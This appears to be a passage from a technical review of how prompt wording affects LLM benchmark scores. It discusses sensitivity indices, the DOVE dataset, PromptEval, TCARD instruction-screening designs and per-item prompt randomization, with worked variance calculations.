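The target of estimating the variance to within 0.01 is too loose to be useful for a sensitivity analysis. On a scale from 0 to 1, a standard deviation of 0.05 is a variance of 0.0025, so even an estimate of zero would meet the target. Estimating a variance well usually takes more prompts than estimating a mean. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from 0.5 to 6.3 times the estimate with three prompts, from 0.7 to 1.8 times with ten, and from 0.88 to 1.16 times with 100.

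In *DOVE* (2025), Habba, Arviv and colleagues collected a much larger sample. They varied five features of multiple-choice prompts: option labels (6 versions), option separators (7), option order (6), instruction phrasing (13) and the number of worked examples (2). This gives 6,552 possible prompts per question. The data set contains more than 250 million outputs from small open-weight models on 7,800 questions. Collecting it took about 5,000 GPU hours, which would cost over $25,000 on a cloud service.

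For each value of a feature, they averaged accuracy over all the other features. The variance of these averages is the numerator of the feature's first-order index. They reported differences in accuracy, such as 8 points between phrasings for the model Mistral, but anyone could calculate the indices from the public data.

One model, OLMo, ranged from 1% to 99% accuracy on the HellaSwag benchmark, depending on the prompt. The order of the answer options may explain much of this range. One version of the prompt puts the correct answer first in every question, so a model that always picks the first option would score 100%. Few evaluators would use such a prompt, and including it could greatly increase the Sobol index for option order.

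Habba and colleagues also searched for good prompts and found that choosing the best value of each feature separately worked better than choosing the best complete prompt observed, until they had tens of millions of observations. This suggests that main effects matter a good deal here, unlike in the study of neutral passages. This may be partly because accuracy is averaged over 100 questions, which removes most of the interaction between a format and a particular question.

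An earlier approach fits a surrogate to a small sample of answers. In 2024, Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduced PromptEval, which models the chance that template $i$ leads to a correct answer on question $j$ as

$$P(Y_{ij} = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ measures how well the template works and $\beta_j$ how hard the question is. The evaluator can estimate $\theta_i$ separately for each template, or predict it from named features such as line breaks and colons. It is also possible to predict it from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the template's text. On MMLU, the method accurately estimated the distribution of scores across 100 templates for the cost of two to four ordinary evaluations.

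The embeddings worked well on all three benchmarks tested, while the named features did poorly on one. An embedding gives a prompt coordinates, but an evaluator can't easily interpret them or decide which to hold fixed. The model also leaves out any interaction between template and question on this scale, so it suits average scores better than single answers. Maia Polo and colleagues left open how to choose the set of templates.

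### Prompts with a limited number of components

Prompt writers can also add optional instructions, but too many at once may confuse a model. In *TCARD*, Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026) developed designs in which every run includes exactly $k$ of the available instructions. They tested 15 instructions, three at a time, on grade-school mathematics problems with Llama 3.1 8B. Each design used 21 of the 455 possible combinations, and they scored each of the 21 on the same 200 problems.

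Switching one component on in such a design means leaving another off, so the components are not independent. Their effects are therefore relative to one another, and the usual Sobol indices don't apply. Each component appears in about four runs, but each pair appears together in 0.6 runs on average, so the design can't measure most pairwise interactions.

To check the results, Xie and colleagues used each design's rankings to build two prompts, one with the three best components and one with the three worst, and tested both on new problems. The worst components lowered accuracy by 4.2 to 7.1 points for eight of the nine designs. Instructions to set up equations or organize the information in a table were particularly harmful. The best components raised accuracy by at most 1.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6. The model solved about 83% of the problems without any of the components, which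 left little room for improvement.

A random selection of 21 combinations did about as well on the new problems as the optimized designs, with a gain of 1.1 points and a loss of 6.7. For this model and task, a small screen could find harmful instructions but could not reliably identify helpful ones.

### A different setting for every item

An evaluator can also average out the effects of wording instead of measuring them. In *Instance-level Randomization*, Li and colleagues draw new worked examples, task descriptions, prompt formats and option labels for each item, then average the score over several runs.

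To see why this helps, let $\sigma_P^2$ be the variance of a prompt's average effect across items, and $\sigma_R^2$ the remaining variance of a single item's result, assumed independent between items. With $m$ items, the variance of the benchmark score is

$$\sigma_P^2 + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{m} \quad \text{with one prompt for all items}, \qquad \frac{\sigma_P^2 + \sigma_R^2}{m} \quad \text{with a new prompt for each}$$

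Suppose the prompt's effect has a standard deviation of 2 points, and the remaining variation adds a variance of 7 squared points to the score on 300 items. Using one prompt for every item gives a total variance of 4 + 7 = 11, while using a new prompt for each item gives 4/300 + 7 ≈ 7.01. The standard error falls from 3.3 points to 2.6 without any additional model calls.

Li and colleagues needed about three runs to reach a standard deviation of 2 points, while the usual method of changing one factor between runs needed about 6.5. Part of this saving comes from varying several factors instead of one, so not all of it is due to changing them for every item. They also calculated the probability that two models would swap places, averaged over true differences of 0 to 40 points. Randomizing all four factors for each item reduced this probability by 12% to 32%, depending on the benchmark.

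Randomizing is better than screening when an evaluator wants only an average score or a fair comparison. Randomizing needs only a few runs, whereas screening can take hundreds. Randomizing also suits cases where interactions between prompt features are so common that no feature can safely be fixed.

But an average over prompts doesn't measure how a model behaves under its worst prompt. The average's standard error can also mislead a developer who will use one fixed prompt for every request. In the example, even if the evaluator estimated the average perfectly, that developer's results would still vary by 2 points depending on the prompt chosen.

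Because the settings are assigned at random, evaluators can recover some of the lost information by recording which ones were used for each item. With 300 items and three runs, they could compare the 450 or so answers given with a feature to the 450 given without it. If accuracy is about 70%, the difference would have a standard error of about 3 points, or somewhat less after adjusting for the difficulty of the items. That is precise enough to detect the effect of a broken format, but not the effects of most differences in phrasing.
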